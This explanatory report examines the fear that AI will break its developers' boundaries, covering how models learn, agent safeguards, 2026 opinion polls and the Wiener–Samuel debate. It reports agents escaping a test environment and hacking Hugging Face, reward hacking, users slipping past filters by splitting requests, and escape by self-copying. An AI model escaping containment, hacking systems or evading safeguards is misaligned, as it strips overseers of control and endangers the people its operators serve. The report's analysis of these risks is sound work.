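# The fear that fast-improving AI will break the boundaries its developers set

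## How AI systems learn and what boundaries developers set

Many people fear that AI systems are improving so fast that they will soon break the limits their developers set. They worry that nobody will then be able to steer the systems or switch them off.

This report concerns general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These programs write text and code, answer questions and, increasingly, carry out long jobs on a computer. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the strongest ones. The models mostly do not learn like a pupil who improves with each lesson. A "boundary" is any limit a developer sets on what an AI system does, whether the developer trains it into the model, builds it around the model or writes it down as company policy.

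### How a model learns

A model is a very large collection of numbers called weights. Each weight sets how strongly one small unit of calculation influences another. The weights start out random, and a training program, rather than a person, adjusts them slightly whenever the model's output misses a target.

In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word of a text. It assigns a probability to every word that could follow a passage, and the training program computes a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability given to the word that actually came next. The penalty is 0.69 if that probability was 50% and 4.6 if it was 1%. The program then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the penalty and moves on to the next passage. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis by more than 100 independent experts, this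 stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a "base model", which can continue almost any text, including a recipe or a threat, but does not consistently answer questions or refuse them.

Those habits come from feedback. People, or another AI model following written principles, compare answers and mark the better one. Developers then adjust the weights to make the preferred kind of answer more likely.

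The next stage is reinforcement learning on tasks, which is training by trial and error in which behaviour that earns a higher score becomes more likely. For example, in a programming exercise with an automatic test, the model produces many attempts, a computer tests each one, and the training program strengthens whatever patterns of steps led to a pass. No one has to show the model a solution. This is a large part of why the method is powerful, and also of why it is prone to its best-known weakness, reward hacking, where a model earns a high score in a way the designers did not intend. Developers use similar training to get models to write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Capability, measured by the tasks a system can complete, used to rise mainly because developers made models bigger. Since early 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*,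 more of the gains have come from these later training stages and from letting models compute for longer on each question.

### What changes after release

When a company releases a model, its weights normally stop changing. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out that telling a chatbot it did a good job has no effect on the weights. The company may keep the conversation and train a later model on it, but the next customer gets the same weights. So most of what people call accelerating learning is companies replacing models with more capable ones. Cursor, which makes a code editor, said that most providers change the model users get only with a named release every few months.

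A model can learn within a single conversation. If someone pastes in a company's style guide, the model can write letters in that style for the rest of the session. But the style guide is only in the model's context, the text it can draw on at that moment, and doesn't change the model's weights. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which a person keeps old memories but cannot form new ones.

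Chatbots that seem to remember a user from last month rely on a separate database of notes, which the software looks up and pastes into the context. These notes can change a model's behaviour quite a lot even when its weights are fixed. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) ran two models with fixed weights on 97 simulated bank-service tasks, four times each, and let the system write itself a short rule after every attempt. Telling the weaker model only whether it had passed or failed raised its success rate to 1.6 times the baseline, and showing it the correct solution after each failure raised it to 2.6 times. The stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, went from about 25% to 40% with corrections. An ordinary office should expect smaller gains, because the researchers' company makes the memory store they tested, the tasks were repeated, and the feedback was never wrong.

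People can read and delete an AI system's memory, which matters for control. A bad note in a database is easy to remove, but removing a harmful pattern from the weights requires altering the model's parameters. Nobody yet knows how to do that reliably, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*.

Researchers use the term continual learning for systems that keep acquiring knowledge while in use. The form most relevant to the fear updates the model's weights. Two obstacles have held it back. The first is "catastrophic forgetting", in which new training overwrites old skills. The second is assurance. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) explains that a released model's test results, attack reviews and outside sign-offs all apply to one exact file, so they lapse if the file changes. The computer scientist Yejin Choi made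 a similar point at Davos in early 2026, warning that earlier safety tests may stop being valid for a model that keeps learning.

Early that year Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that 2026 would bring a satisfying solution. Going by what companies have shown in public, it did not. On 27 October Google Research's *The sleep framework* still described released models as "largely static", and in December, according to Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2026), firms still had to guide their models over and over, as though they were new employees. (That article profiles a start-up selling a remedy, but the complaint is a common one.)

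Researchers have made progress on models that keep learning. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) tested an experimental model that updated its weights from conversations. It started level with its comparison model on a user's preferences, and after 50 interactions it won over 85% of comparisons. Google's sleep framework gives a model an offline phase in which it moves recent information into newly opened weights to preserve the old ones. The tests used small open models of 1.7 and 8 billion weights, and Search Engine Journal's *Google's Next Update Won't Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* noted that Google has announced no plan to deploy the method. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that an earlier design from the same Google team was probably "just making the model forget a little bit less".

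The most striking result, and the least certain, comes from a paper posted in November 2026 by a group led from the University of Illinois. In it, a model with 27 billion weights edited some of those weights itself. The best edit raised its accuracy on 490 unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. However, the model withdrew its edit in five of the eight reported sessions under the same protocol, and three smaller versions either made no edit or made edits that broke them. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) found no independent replication.

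Among companies that retrain models on user interactions, Cursor has gone furthest. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company retrains its coding model, Composer. Cursor collects billions of words' worth of user interactions, turns the users' reactions into scores, adjusts the model's weights, runs tests and releases the result. One round takes about five hours. The start-up Trajectory sells a similar service for openly downloadable models, with clients that include the legal-AI firm Harvey, and its founders insist on keeping people in control of the training, Inc. Russia reported. Noeri, which Choi co-founded, promises to send every change to a person for approval.

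Even at Cursor, each version is a fixed file that goes through tests before users get it. But shorter gaps between versions leave less time for checking, and a five-hour gap is long enough for automated tests but not for a careful outside review. If developers of the most capable models released versions that often, the weights would still stay fixed in use, but that would be much less reassuring. *Are we in a continual learning overhang* argues that models may soon be able to learn by updating their weights during use, while technical safety research still tends to assume frozen weights. For now, the fear is best read as a claim about changes from one model to the next.

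### What an agent is

An agent is an AI model that is given tools and a goal and takes many steps without a person approving each one. The model only produces text, and software called scaffolding turns that text into action. The scaffolding sends the model the goal and the current state of the job, receives a command such as "open this file", carries it out, and reports the result to the model. It repeats this loop until the job ends.

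Suppose a furniture wholesaler buys such an agent for its accounts office. The agent can read the invoice mailbox, search the order database and use the bank's payment portal. The wholesaler tells it to clear the month's 1,000 invoices by Friday. If a chatbot misjudged an invoice, it would give a clerk bad advice that the clerk might catch, but the agent could make a mistaken payment itself.

### Five kinds of boundary

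The most basic boundary is trained-in behaviour. Developers use feedback and reinforcement learning to make some conduct likely and other conduct unlikely. For example, a chatbot can be trained to ask for confirmation before it deletes a folder of photographs. Training also makes it likely that an agent in the accounts office will stop and ask a clerk when a familiar supplier's invoice arrives with a new bank account number. OpenAI describes the conduct it aims for in a public document, the Model Spec, which it revised in November 2026, as the blogger thezvi noted in *AI #193*.

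Training changes how likely the model is to take an action, but no line of code in the model forbids anything. If the agent wrongly let through one such decision in 1,000, and the lapses were independent, the chance of at least one lapse in 1,000 decisions would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real lapses are probably less independent, because an odd phrasing that causes one lapse will tend to cause another, and a fraudster who finds that phrasing could reuse it. More training can lower the rate, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, current techniques do not lower it as far as many high-stakes uses require.

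Developers train AI systems to refuse harmful requests, and they add filters as a further guard against people who want to misuse them. A filter is a separate program, often a smaller AI model, that checks what goes into the main model and what comes out, and blocks anything it classes as dangerous. Filters are meant to stop someone who asks a chatbot how to make a nerve agent, or the wholesaler's disgruntled clerk, who tells the AI agent to write to customers in a supplier's name and give the clerk's own account number. The clerk may succeed by asking for a harmless template first and changing the number later, since users can still sometimes get round safeguards by rephrasing a request or splitting it into small steps. A filter that is itself a trained model also makes some errors. And because filters screen for harmful content, they will probably miss an agent that opens the payroll folder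 while looking for a missing order number, since nothing in that command looks harmful.

Permissions keep the agent out of the payroll folder. The office gives the agent its own account, and the file server blocks that account from opening the folder. The agent can also prepare payments in the bank portal but cannot release them. Containment is stricter and uses technical barriers, such as an isolated test environment with no internet connection, to keep an agent away from systems it may not touch. The developer would have run this agent in such an environment, on made-up invoices, before selling it.

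A technical barrier works differently from a trained tendency. Unless the barrier has a flaw, the server rejects the payroll request every time, whatever text the model produces. If an administrator has left a password in a shared spreadsheet, say, or a bug in the portal lets a "draft" command release money, the barrier fails completely and keeps failing until someone repairs it. A trained tendency can fail even when nobody has made a mistake, but a barrier fails only when somebody has overlooked a flaw and someone or something finds it. Greater capability might make trained behaviour more or less dependable, and it also makes hidden flaws in barriers easier to find.

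Monitoring and human supervision catch some of what gets through. The software logs each step, an automatic monitor flags unusual ones, and a person can approve, reverse or halt the work. At the wholesaler, every payment above €5,000 waits for the head of accounts to click "release". After 300 correct payments, she may start clicking without reading. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output without enough scrutiny. An agent can also finish a bad sequence of steps before anyone opens the alert.

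Developers therefore combine these protections, a strategy known as defence-in-depth. If the agent's trained caution misses one forged invoice in 50 and the head of accounts misses one in ten, together they should miss one in 500, provided the two fail independently. But a very good forgery is likely to fool both. Developers can also lose some of these protections by publishing a model's weights for anyone to download. Users can then run the model outside any monitored environment and remove its safeguards more easily, and the developer cannot recall it.

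Finally, companies set rules for themselves about which models to train, what tests must come first and when to release, as a carmaker might refuse to sell a model before its crash test. Many publish these rules in safety frameworks; twelve companies issued or updated one in 2025, mostly without being legally required to. According to InfoCity's *Anthropic поставил на паузу обучение новой модели Claude из-за риска бесконтрольного саморазвития* (2026), Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next flagship model by six weeks, to January 2027, to work on security and control. It also introduced a 14-day waiting period after training, during which staff may not use a new model to speed up further development. Both steps were prompted by concern about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. The wholesaler would notice such a rule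 only as a late upgrade. No server enforces the rule, so it holds only as long as the company's managers choose to keep it, unless a law takes over that decision.

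## What the public believes about AI escaping control

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, and about eight in ten want their government to make sure it stays under human control. Pollsters asked about AI many times in 2026, most often in the United States, and found worry in every age group and both main parties, though people worried about different things. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from rural Minnesota, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* that his main concern was job losses, including his own, and that he could picture self-driving trucks running on the interstate around the clock. That could happen with AI that does exactly what its owners want. Few pollsters ask directly about the separate fear that AI systems will break the limits their developers set.

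### Four beliefs that headlines merge

Stories about public fear of AI tend to conflate four beliefs: that AI is developing too fast, that it may act on its own, that it may end humanity, and that AI companies do not deserve trust. Someone can hold any one of these and reject the rest.

In a late September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast in the US and 8% said too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). People can give that answer because they worry about jobs, schoolwork, electricity bills or rogue machines. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about its other effects, so worry about work may explain much of the unease about speed.

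The figure of eight in ten comes from the same AP-NORC poll. It measures how many people think it is important for the government to prevent an AI escape, not how many expect one. A person who thinks an escape very unlikely can still call it "extremely important" that the government prevent one. Nearly as many people wanted the government to protect workers.

In early November, the polling firm Russian Field and the science website Naked Science asked 1,800 Russian adults whether fears that AI may escape human control are justified or exaggerated. Of the respondents, 18% said the fears were definitely justified, 41% said they were rather justified, 31% said they were exaggerated, and 10% could not say. Komsomolskaya Pravda (2026) reported that more than 60% called the fears justified, but the two "justified" answers add up to 59%.

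In the United States, a September poll by CBS News and the polling company YouGov came closest to measuring this fear. Most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use the models to harm others. A year earlier, in Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025), 67% of Americans said AI would have unpredictable consequences that people would ultimately be unable to control. They may not have been expressing a fear that AI itself would escape control, since a technology can have uncontrolled effects even when people control each machine, as cars did when they reshaped cities.

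Before the events of 2026, many Americans doubted that AI could act independently. *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2025 survey of 2,519 adults. About 42% agreed at least somewhat that generative AI systems, which produce text or images, can only do what humans tell them to do, while a third disagreed and a quarter took neither side. Only 22% thought such systems could make the right decisions without human supervision. People who believe that AI only follows instructions have little reason to fear that it will escape control, though they may have good reason to fear the people instructing it.

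People also want to keep human judgement in place for reasons unrelated to escape. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked about reading medical scans if AI had proved more accurate than a human. 81% wanted both AI and a human to read them, and 3% would have relied on AI alone. In Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, fewer than one adult in ten would let AI make the final decision, without human supervision, on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or priority for a medical procedure. These people object to handing over the decision, and presumably would object even if the AI stayed within its instructions.

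In late September, 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The poll sampled 1,202 adults, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*. Two weeks earlier, the London firm Public First had asked 2,064 adults, for the news outlet Politico, how great a risk there was that advanced AI would destroy humanity. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that 17% thought it "almost certain", 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. In October, by contrast, only a third of Americans told ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos that the growth of AI carried a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for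 society, oppose more data centers*. In early summer, 27% of registered voters polled by the magazine The Argument said extinction because of AI was likely, according to Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026).

Distrust of AI companies is at least as common as any of these beliefs. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 45% had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29% had not much, and 24% had some or a lot. In a May poll by CBS News (2026), 78% said AI companies and developers were trying to encourage the use of AI to give themselves more power, and 78% said to replace human workers, but 71% also said to make scientific and medical advances. So people suspect the companies of selfish aims without denying that the products are useful.

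About half of those in the Politico poll thought that AI leaders who warn the technology could kill humanity believe what they are saying, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. Distrust of companies can even conflict with the fear of escape, because an AI that always obeyed a company would not reassure somebody who feared the company. But that distrust is relevant to the rules that companies set for themselves. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% wanted the law or some other authority to require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development.

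### The questions side by side

| Poll and dates | People interviewed | Question | Answers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September 2026 | 1,202 US adults | How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival? | Very 38%, somewhat 35%, not so or not at all 25% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Quinnipiac, same poll | 1,202 US adults | Which concerns you more: humans using AI to harm humanity, or autonomous AI agents harming it? | Humans 52%, agents 33%, no opinion 12% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
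| AP-NORC, 24–28 September 2026 | 2,140 US adults | Is AI developing too fast, too slow or about right? | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% | Los Angeles Times |
| AP-NORC, same poll | 2,140 US adults | How important is it for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control? | Extremely or very: about 80% | Los Angeles Times |
| CBS/YouGov, 16–18 September 2026 | 2,051 US adults | Do you worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people? That people will use them to harm others? | Most worry about the models, even more about people | CBS News |
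| Politico/Public First, 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 US adults | How great is the risk that advanced AI destroys humanity? | Almost certain 17%, significant 20%, moderate 26% | Anadolu Agency |
| ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos, October 2026 | US adults | How high is the risk of human extinction due to the growth of AI? | High 33% | The Pulse of NH |
| The Argument, 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered US voters | Is it likely that humanity goes extinct because of AI? | Likely 27% | Jain |
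| Reuters/Ipsos, August 2025 | US adults | Will AI have unpredictable consequences that people ultimately cannot control? | Yes 67% | Ipsos |
| CBS/YouGov, 13–15 May 2026 | US adults | Are AI companies trying to encourage AI's use to give themselves more power? | Yes 78%, no 22% | CBS News |
| Russian Field, 3–6 November 2026 | 1,800 Russian adults | Are fears that AI may escape human control justified or exaggerated? | Justified 59%, exaggerated 31%, unsure 10% | Komsomolskaya Pravda |

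### How wording moves the answer

Within five months, American pollsters reported that anywhere from 27% to 73% of respondents fear AI will end humanity. Most of that spread probably comes from differences in the questions. Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were that future systems "could potentially" threaten human survival, and a careful person can be somewhat concerned about a 1% chance. Politico's headline figure of about two-thirds includes everyone who saw a "moderate" risk. The Argument asked what was likely, which is a much stricter standard.

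The polls agree far more closely if we count only the strongest answers. In Quinnipiac's poll, 38% were very concerned, and in Politico's, 37% thought the destruction of humanity almost certain or a significant risk. The other two figures, 33% and 27%, already measure strong answers. So between a quarter and two-fifths of Americans express a serious fear of extinction, and perhaps another quarter to a third are uneasy about it.

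It is less clear how much weight people give that fear. Only 6% of voters in The Argument's poll named AI as one of their top two issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but didn't name AI. It is hard to believe both that one adult in six is almost certain AI will destroy humanity, as Politico's figures suggest, and that nearly all of them care more about two other issues. Some people probably pick the most drastic answer to express dislike of AI. But a person could also sincerely fear AI and see no point in voting on it. Theusch, the truck driver, said there wasn't anything he could do to control it.

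When Quinnipiac made people choose, 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing harm and 52% about humans using AI to do it. People with both worries had to pick the greater one, so the 33% doesn't measure how many Americans fear AI acting on its own. CBS and YouGov measured the two worries separately, and majorities held both. The 33% is also compatible with Quinnipiac's finding that 73% are concerned about human survival. Together, the two results imply that at least 40% of adults are concerned about survival but don't name agents as the greater worry. Some of them may be thinking of a dictator or a terrorist with a very capable AI.

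The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026) describes another forced choice, between AI disrupting the economy and AI falling out of human control. Voters leaned towards economic disruption. Together with the Quinnipiac result, this suggests that many people do worry about AI escaping control, but that it is seldom their main worry.

Poll results also depend on whether people are offered a middle option. Politico's pollsters asked people to choose between pausing development to reduce the risks, because AI is "good enough", and continuing it because of the benefits. 48% chose the pause and 31% chose to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% wanted to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred slowing down. CBS and YouGov found that very few people wanted to stop AI completely.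 Many of those who chose a pause in the Politico poll would probably have accepted a slowdown if offered one, so 48% isn't a reliable count of people who want development to halt.

A survey question can also mention crossing boundaries without measuring the fear that AI will escape control. In the survey by Eom and colleagues, 59% at least somewhat agreed that using AI in science and technology would cross boundaries that should not be crossed. The boundaries here are moral, and the people using AI cross them. Nearby statements in the questionnaire were about controlling nature in ways humans shouldn't and blurring the line between what is human and what isn't. Someone who objects to cloning pets could agree for similar moral reasons, even if they had never heard of AI agents.

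Short labels in a results table can mislead in the same way. Early in 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked people what effect AI would have on relations between the United States and China, and 43% expected a negative one. The centre's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) worded the item that way in May, but by August its tables listed the same answers under "U.S. competition with China". A reader could easily take that label to mean that 43% expected AI to make the United States less competitive.

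Some surveys cannot show what the public believes. California Insider's *Survey Reveals Growing Concerns About Artificial Intelligence* reported that 88% of readers thought AI was advancing faster than our ability to control it, and that 76% expected advanced systems to develop objectives no human had specified. These readers, apparently of the newspaper The Epoch Times, selected themselves. People who worry about AI are more likely to fill in a questionnaire about it, and a larger sample would not correct for that.

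### Age, party and use of AI

Young Americans are gloomier about AI than older ones. Pointer (2026), in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*, describes 70% of people under 30 and 60% of those aged 60 and over as wanting AI slowed, which goes further than saying it is developing too fast. In the October poll by ABC, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 65% of people under 30 called AI bad for society, against 53% of those aged 40 and over.

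Young Russians, by contrast, are the least worried age group in their country. Among those aged 18 to 29, 49% called fears of losing control of AI justified, and the share rises with each age group to 68% among people over 60. Russia and the United States may really differ, but so do the questions, since the Russian one was about control and the American ones were about speed or society.

The American age gap seems to reflect general pessimism about AI more than a specific fear that it will escape control. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which covers both of the centre's 2026 surveys, reports that 67% of people aged 18 to 29 expected AI to harm the environment, compared with 35% of those over 65. For jobs, the figures were 69% and 50%. The gap was much smaller for privacy and data security (72% and 64%), arguably the closest of these topics to an AI agent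 going where it shouldn't. The surveys did not ask about losing control of AI.

In the AP-NORC poll, similar shares of Democrats and Republicans thought it highly important to keep AI under human control, but 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too quickly. The partisan gap on extinction depends on which level of risk is counted. In ABC's poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk. But in Politico's poll, according to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), 17% of both Trump and Harris voters thought the destruction of humanity almost certain. The gap was mostly in the next category down, "significant" risk, which 26% of Harris voters and 17% of Trump voters chose.

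This partisan pattern is new and might not last. Rutgers University found that 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident in late 2024 that AI would act in the public interest. By the summer of 2026 the figures were 44% and 56%, though overall confidence had barely moved. People were likely taking their cue from politics, with President Trump resisting calls to slow AI down, since nothing about the technology itself would make the two parties swap places. In October 2025, Eom and colleagues asked how risky AI would be for society and still found hardly any gap, with 49% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans choosing one of the two highest of five categories.

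People who use AI tend to expect more good from it. In Annenberg's summer survey, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to have a negative effect on the country over ten years, compared with 29% of heavy users. Familiarity may reassure people, or people who dislike AI may avoid it, and the survey can't separate these explanations. But frequent users are not much less worried about AI. Rutgers researchers found that 48% of daily users described themselves as worried about it, compared with half of all adults, and in Annenberg's data heavy users were just as pessimistic about privacy as people who never used AI.

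People who use AI daily are not much better informed. The Rutgers team asked people to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, and the average score was 48%, about what random guessing would give if everyone had to choose between two answers. Daily users averaged 49%, although 82% of them said they understood the basics. So a large poll majority, whichever way it leans, is poor evidence about what AI systems will do.

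AI researchers know far more about AI than the public does, and many of them take the fear seriously. In late 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). One group gave a median probability of 5% that AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. A different group, asked how likely the same outcome was as a result of humans being unable to control advanced AI, gave a median of 10%. A disaster with that specific cause can't be more probable than one with any AI-related cause. Wording therefore affects specialists' answers too, and naming a cause seems to have made the disaster easier to imagine.

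The researchers' numbers are also hard to compare with the public's. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% might well tell a pollster that the risk is "moderate" and that they are "somewhat concerned", which would add to the figures behind the alarming headlines. And these researchers answered before AI agents were in wide use.

### Whether worry rose after the summer of 2026

In July OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Other incidents became public over the following weeks. Polls that repeated a question show that most of the measurable rise in public fear came before these events.

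Pew Research Center (2026) has the longest series of polls. It asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned than excited was 37% in November 2021 and 38% in December 2022. After ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022, it rose to 52% by the summer of 2023. It has stayed within two points of that since, and was 52% again in June 2026. Fear of catastrophe was also already common by the summer of 2023. In Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023), a majority of those polled that May believed that AI could threaten civilisation.

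*More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports a later rise in Quinnipiac's polls, where the share of Americans who thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose 11 points in a year to 55% in March 2026. Pew's figure hardly changed over a similar period, from 50% to 52%. One possible reason is that Pew offers a middle answer, which 37% chose in June, while Quinnipiac asks people to pick a side. People with mixed feelings may have moved towards answering "harm" in Quinnipiac's poll while still choosing Pew's middle answer. Worry about jobs probably contributed to the rise, since the share who expected AI to reduce job opportunities grew by 14 points in the same Quinnipiac polls. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* also reports that more people expect harm and job losses than in past years.

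Some measures of concern rose, but the Foundation for American Innovation, which favours technological progress, reported in July that the share of voters worried about AI had fallen over three years, to around four in ten. Slightly more voters expected AI to be helpful (42%) than harmful (39%).

Quinnipiac provides the best comparison across the summer because it asked the harm question in March and again in late September. The share expecting more harm than good went from 55% to 53%. The margins of error were 3.3 and 3.5 points, so the margin on the difference is √(3.3² + 3.5²), or about 4.8 points. The true change could therefore range from a fall of nearly seven points to a rise of nearly three. These results make a surge in general hostility to AI after the incidents very unlikely.

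Annenberg's two surveys captured little of the public reaction to the incidents because the second round ended too early. The centre interviewed 1,330 adults between 17 February and 20 March and 1,320 between 16 June and 19 July. The results do show that the overall mood was steady beforehand. The share expecting AI to harm the country went from 42% to 39%, well within the range of chance. Over the same four months, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%, so the survey could detect a change in opinion.

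Annenberg could also compare each person's answers across the two rounds, because 1,241 people took part in both. The correlation between their answers on AI's expected effect on the country was 0.64, where 1 would mean that everybody kept the same position relative to everybody else. Quite a lot of people changed their answers, but the changes roughly cancelled out. Many of these opinions are loosely held, so a swing of two or three points deserves little weight.

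Comparing polls from different pollsters can produce opposite trends. *Americans uneasy with AI, crypto even as they spend big on midterms* (Viral Trends Report, 2026), a repost of a Politico article, reported that 44% of respondents in April said AI was developing too quickly. *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (Tech Newsday, 2026) reported a figure of 71% from an Economist/YouGov poll in May. AP-NORC's figure in September was 64%, which would imply a rise of 20 points since April or a fall of seven since May.

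The specific fear of AI escaping control may still have grown. "More harm than good in your daily life" is a poor measure of it, because someone could have become much more afraid of autonomous agents while still finding a chatbot useful. In the October poll by ABC, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, more than saw a high risk of many jobs disappearing. That would fit a public that had been following the news, but people could just as well have been thinking of criminals using AI tools. Without the same question from the spring, the poll also can't show whether concern had increased.

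Even a clear rise would be hard to attribute to the incidents. The heads of several AI companies called for slower development in September, while Politico was polling and shortly before Quinnipiac and AP-NORC began. Midterm candidates were also arguing over data centres, and AI and cryptocurrency groups were spending heavily on the campaign. To separate these influences, a pollster would need to have asked the same people twice about AI acting on its own, shortly before July and again before the September warnings, and to have recorded which of them had heard about Hugging Face.

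## The argument behind the fear and its critics

A fear's popularity has little bearing on whether it is justified. The reasoning behind this fear is older than any AI company, and two men who knew about learning machines were already arguing over it in 1960.

### Wiener and Samuel in 1960

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he entirely rejected a common reassurance at the time, that nothing can come out of a machine unless somebody has put it in.

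Wiener's main example was a program that played checkers. The simplest game programs give fixed weights to things like captured pieces and freedom of movement, then make the move with the highest total. A learning program also stops now and then to review the record of past games and work out which weights would have best matched the wins. After 10 to 20 hours of this, the checkers program could beat the man who had programmed it. Wiener concluded that such machines "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their makers.

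That claim went too far, because a man who loses at checkers to his own program can still unplug it, and the program could only choose moves. Wiener's better argument was that a machine can escape people's control without being more intelligent than they are. If it acts faster than anyone can follow, people may understand what it is doing only after it has finished. An off switch does not solve this, because somebody has to know when to use it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand up because he gets no signals about where his limbs are.

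Speed matters most when the machine has the wrong goal, a problem seen today in reward hacking. A bottle factory set to maximise production could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he realised he should stop it. A machine trained on war games could win on points at the cost of the country's survival. Wiener wrote that if people cannot step in once a machine has started, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

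Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the checkers program, replied in Science that September. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote, in the extract in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that a machine has no will and that, apart from the odd malfunction, nothing comes out that was not put in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. In drafts from March 1981, Samuel (1981) still called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" and complained that people who shared them were blaming the computer for human failings. But he admitted that computers had become far better at handling information than Wiener had expected, and thought the latest chips would have worried Wiener even more.

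Samuel was right that training adds nothing mysterious. A model's behaviour comes from the texts, feedback and scoring rules that its developers chose, and it can do damage without having a will. But "rules specified by the programmer" is a poor description of a modern model, whose weights no person wrote or can read as instructions. In a sense, developers put in whatever behaviour comes out, but possibly without knowing it. This was already slightly true of Samuel's own program, though he could look at its short list of weights.

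Wiener's argument from speed has held up better than his 1960 example of a fast machine that could only play checkers, because today's agents aren't confined to a game.

### Four premises and a conclusion

The modern argument has four premises:

1. AI capability grows fast, and the growth may be speeding up.
2. More capable systems act outside their boundaries more often, or with greater effect.
3. People's ability to notice and correct this grows more slowly.
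4. Developers will not slow down enough to close the gap.

The conclusion is that AI systems will pass their boundaries in ways that nobody can undo.

The argument requires only a weak form of its first premise, that capability grows faster than people's ability to correct mistakes. Growth does not have to accelerate, so showing that progress is steady would not refute the argument. Acceleration would leave people less time to prepare. If growth stopped tomorrow, today's risks would remain, but people would have a chance to catch up with them.

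The second premise can hold even if newer models obey better. Suppose a company's agents do a million jobs a year and overstep a boundary in one job out of 10,000, and staff catch and reverse 99% of those breaches. That makes 100 breaches, one of which gets through. The next year the company buys a more capable model that oversteps half as often, and its greater ability leads the company to give it ten million jobs. Now there are 500 breaches and five get through. To get back to one, the staff would have to catch 99.8%. Each breach may also do more harm, because the model is more capable. The premise fails only if obedience improves fast enough to outweigh both the added jobs and the added harm per breach.

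Most of the argument depends on the third premise. If people's ability to catch and repair breaches keeps up, AI systems will still fail, perhaps often, but the failures will be more like near misses in aviation, which investigators study to make later aircraft safer.

If the fourth premise is false, the conclusion fails even if the other three are true. However, one cautious company is not enough if its rivals carry on, and a slowdown helps only if developers use the time to improve their safeguards.

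The four premises together don't quite establish the conclusion. They imply that uncorrected breaches will become more frequent or more harmful. For the outcome to be irreversible, at least one breach must also be beyond repair (for example, a system that copies itself onto so many machines that no one can find every copy), and it must happen before smaller failures frighten people into fixing the problem. A sceptic can therefore accept all four premises and still expect a series of harmful but recoverable accidents.

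The word "will" is also too strong. Many of the better-informed people who make this argument claim only that the risk is unacceptably high, and because the harm would be permanent, even a fairly small probability could make it so. This makes the claim hard to test. In *AI #194*, thezvi warns that if 2027 passes quietly, people will wrongly treat everyone who saw a serious chance of disaster as discredited. He is right that a forecaster who gave a probability should lose only some credibility. But the loss should grow with each quiet year, because an argument that no number of quiet years could weaken would not be worth much.

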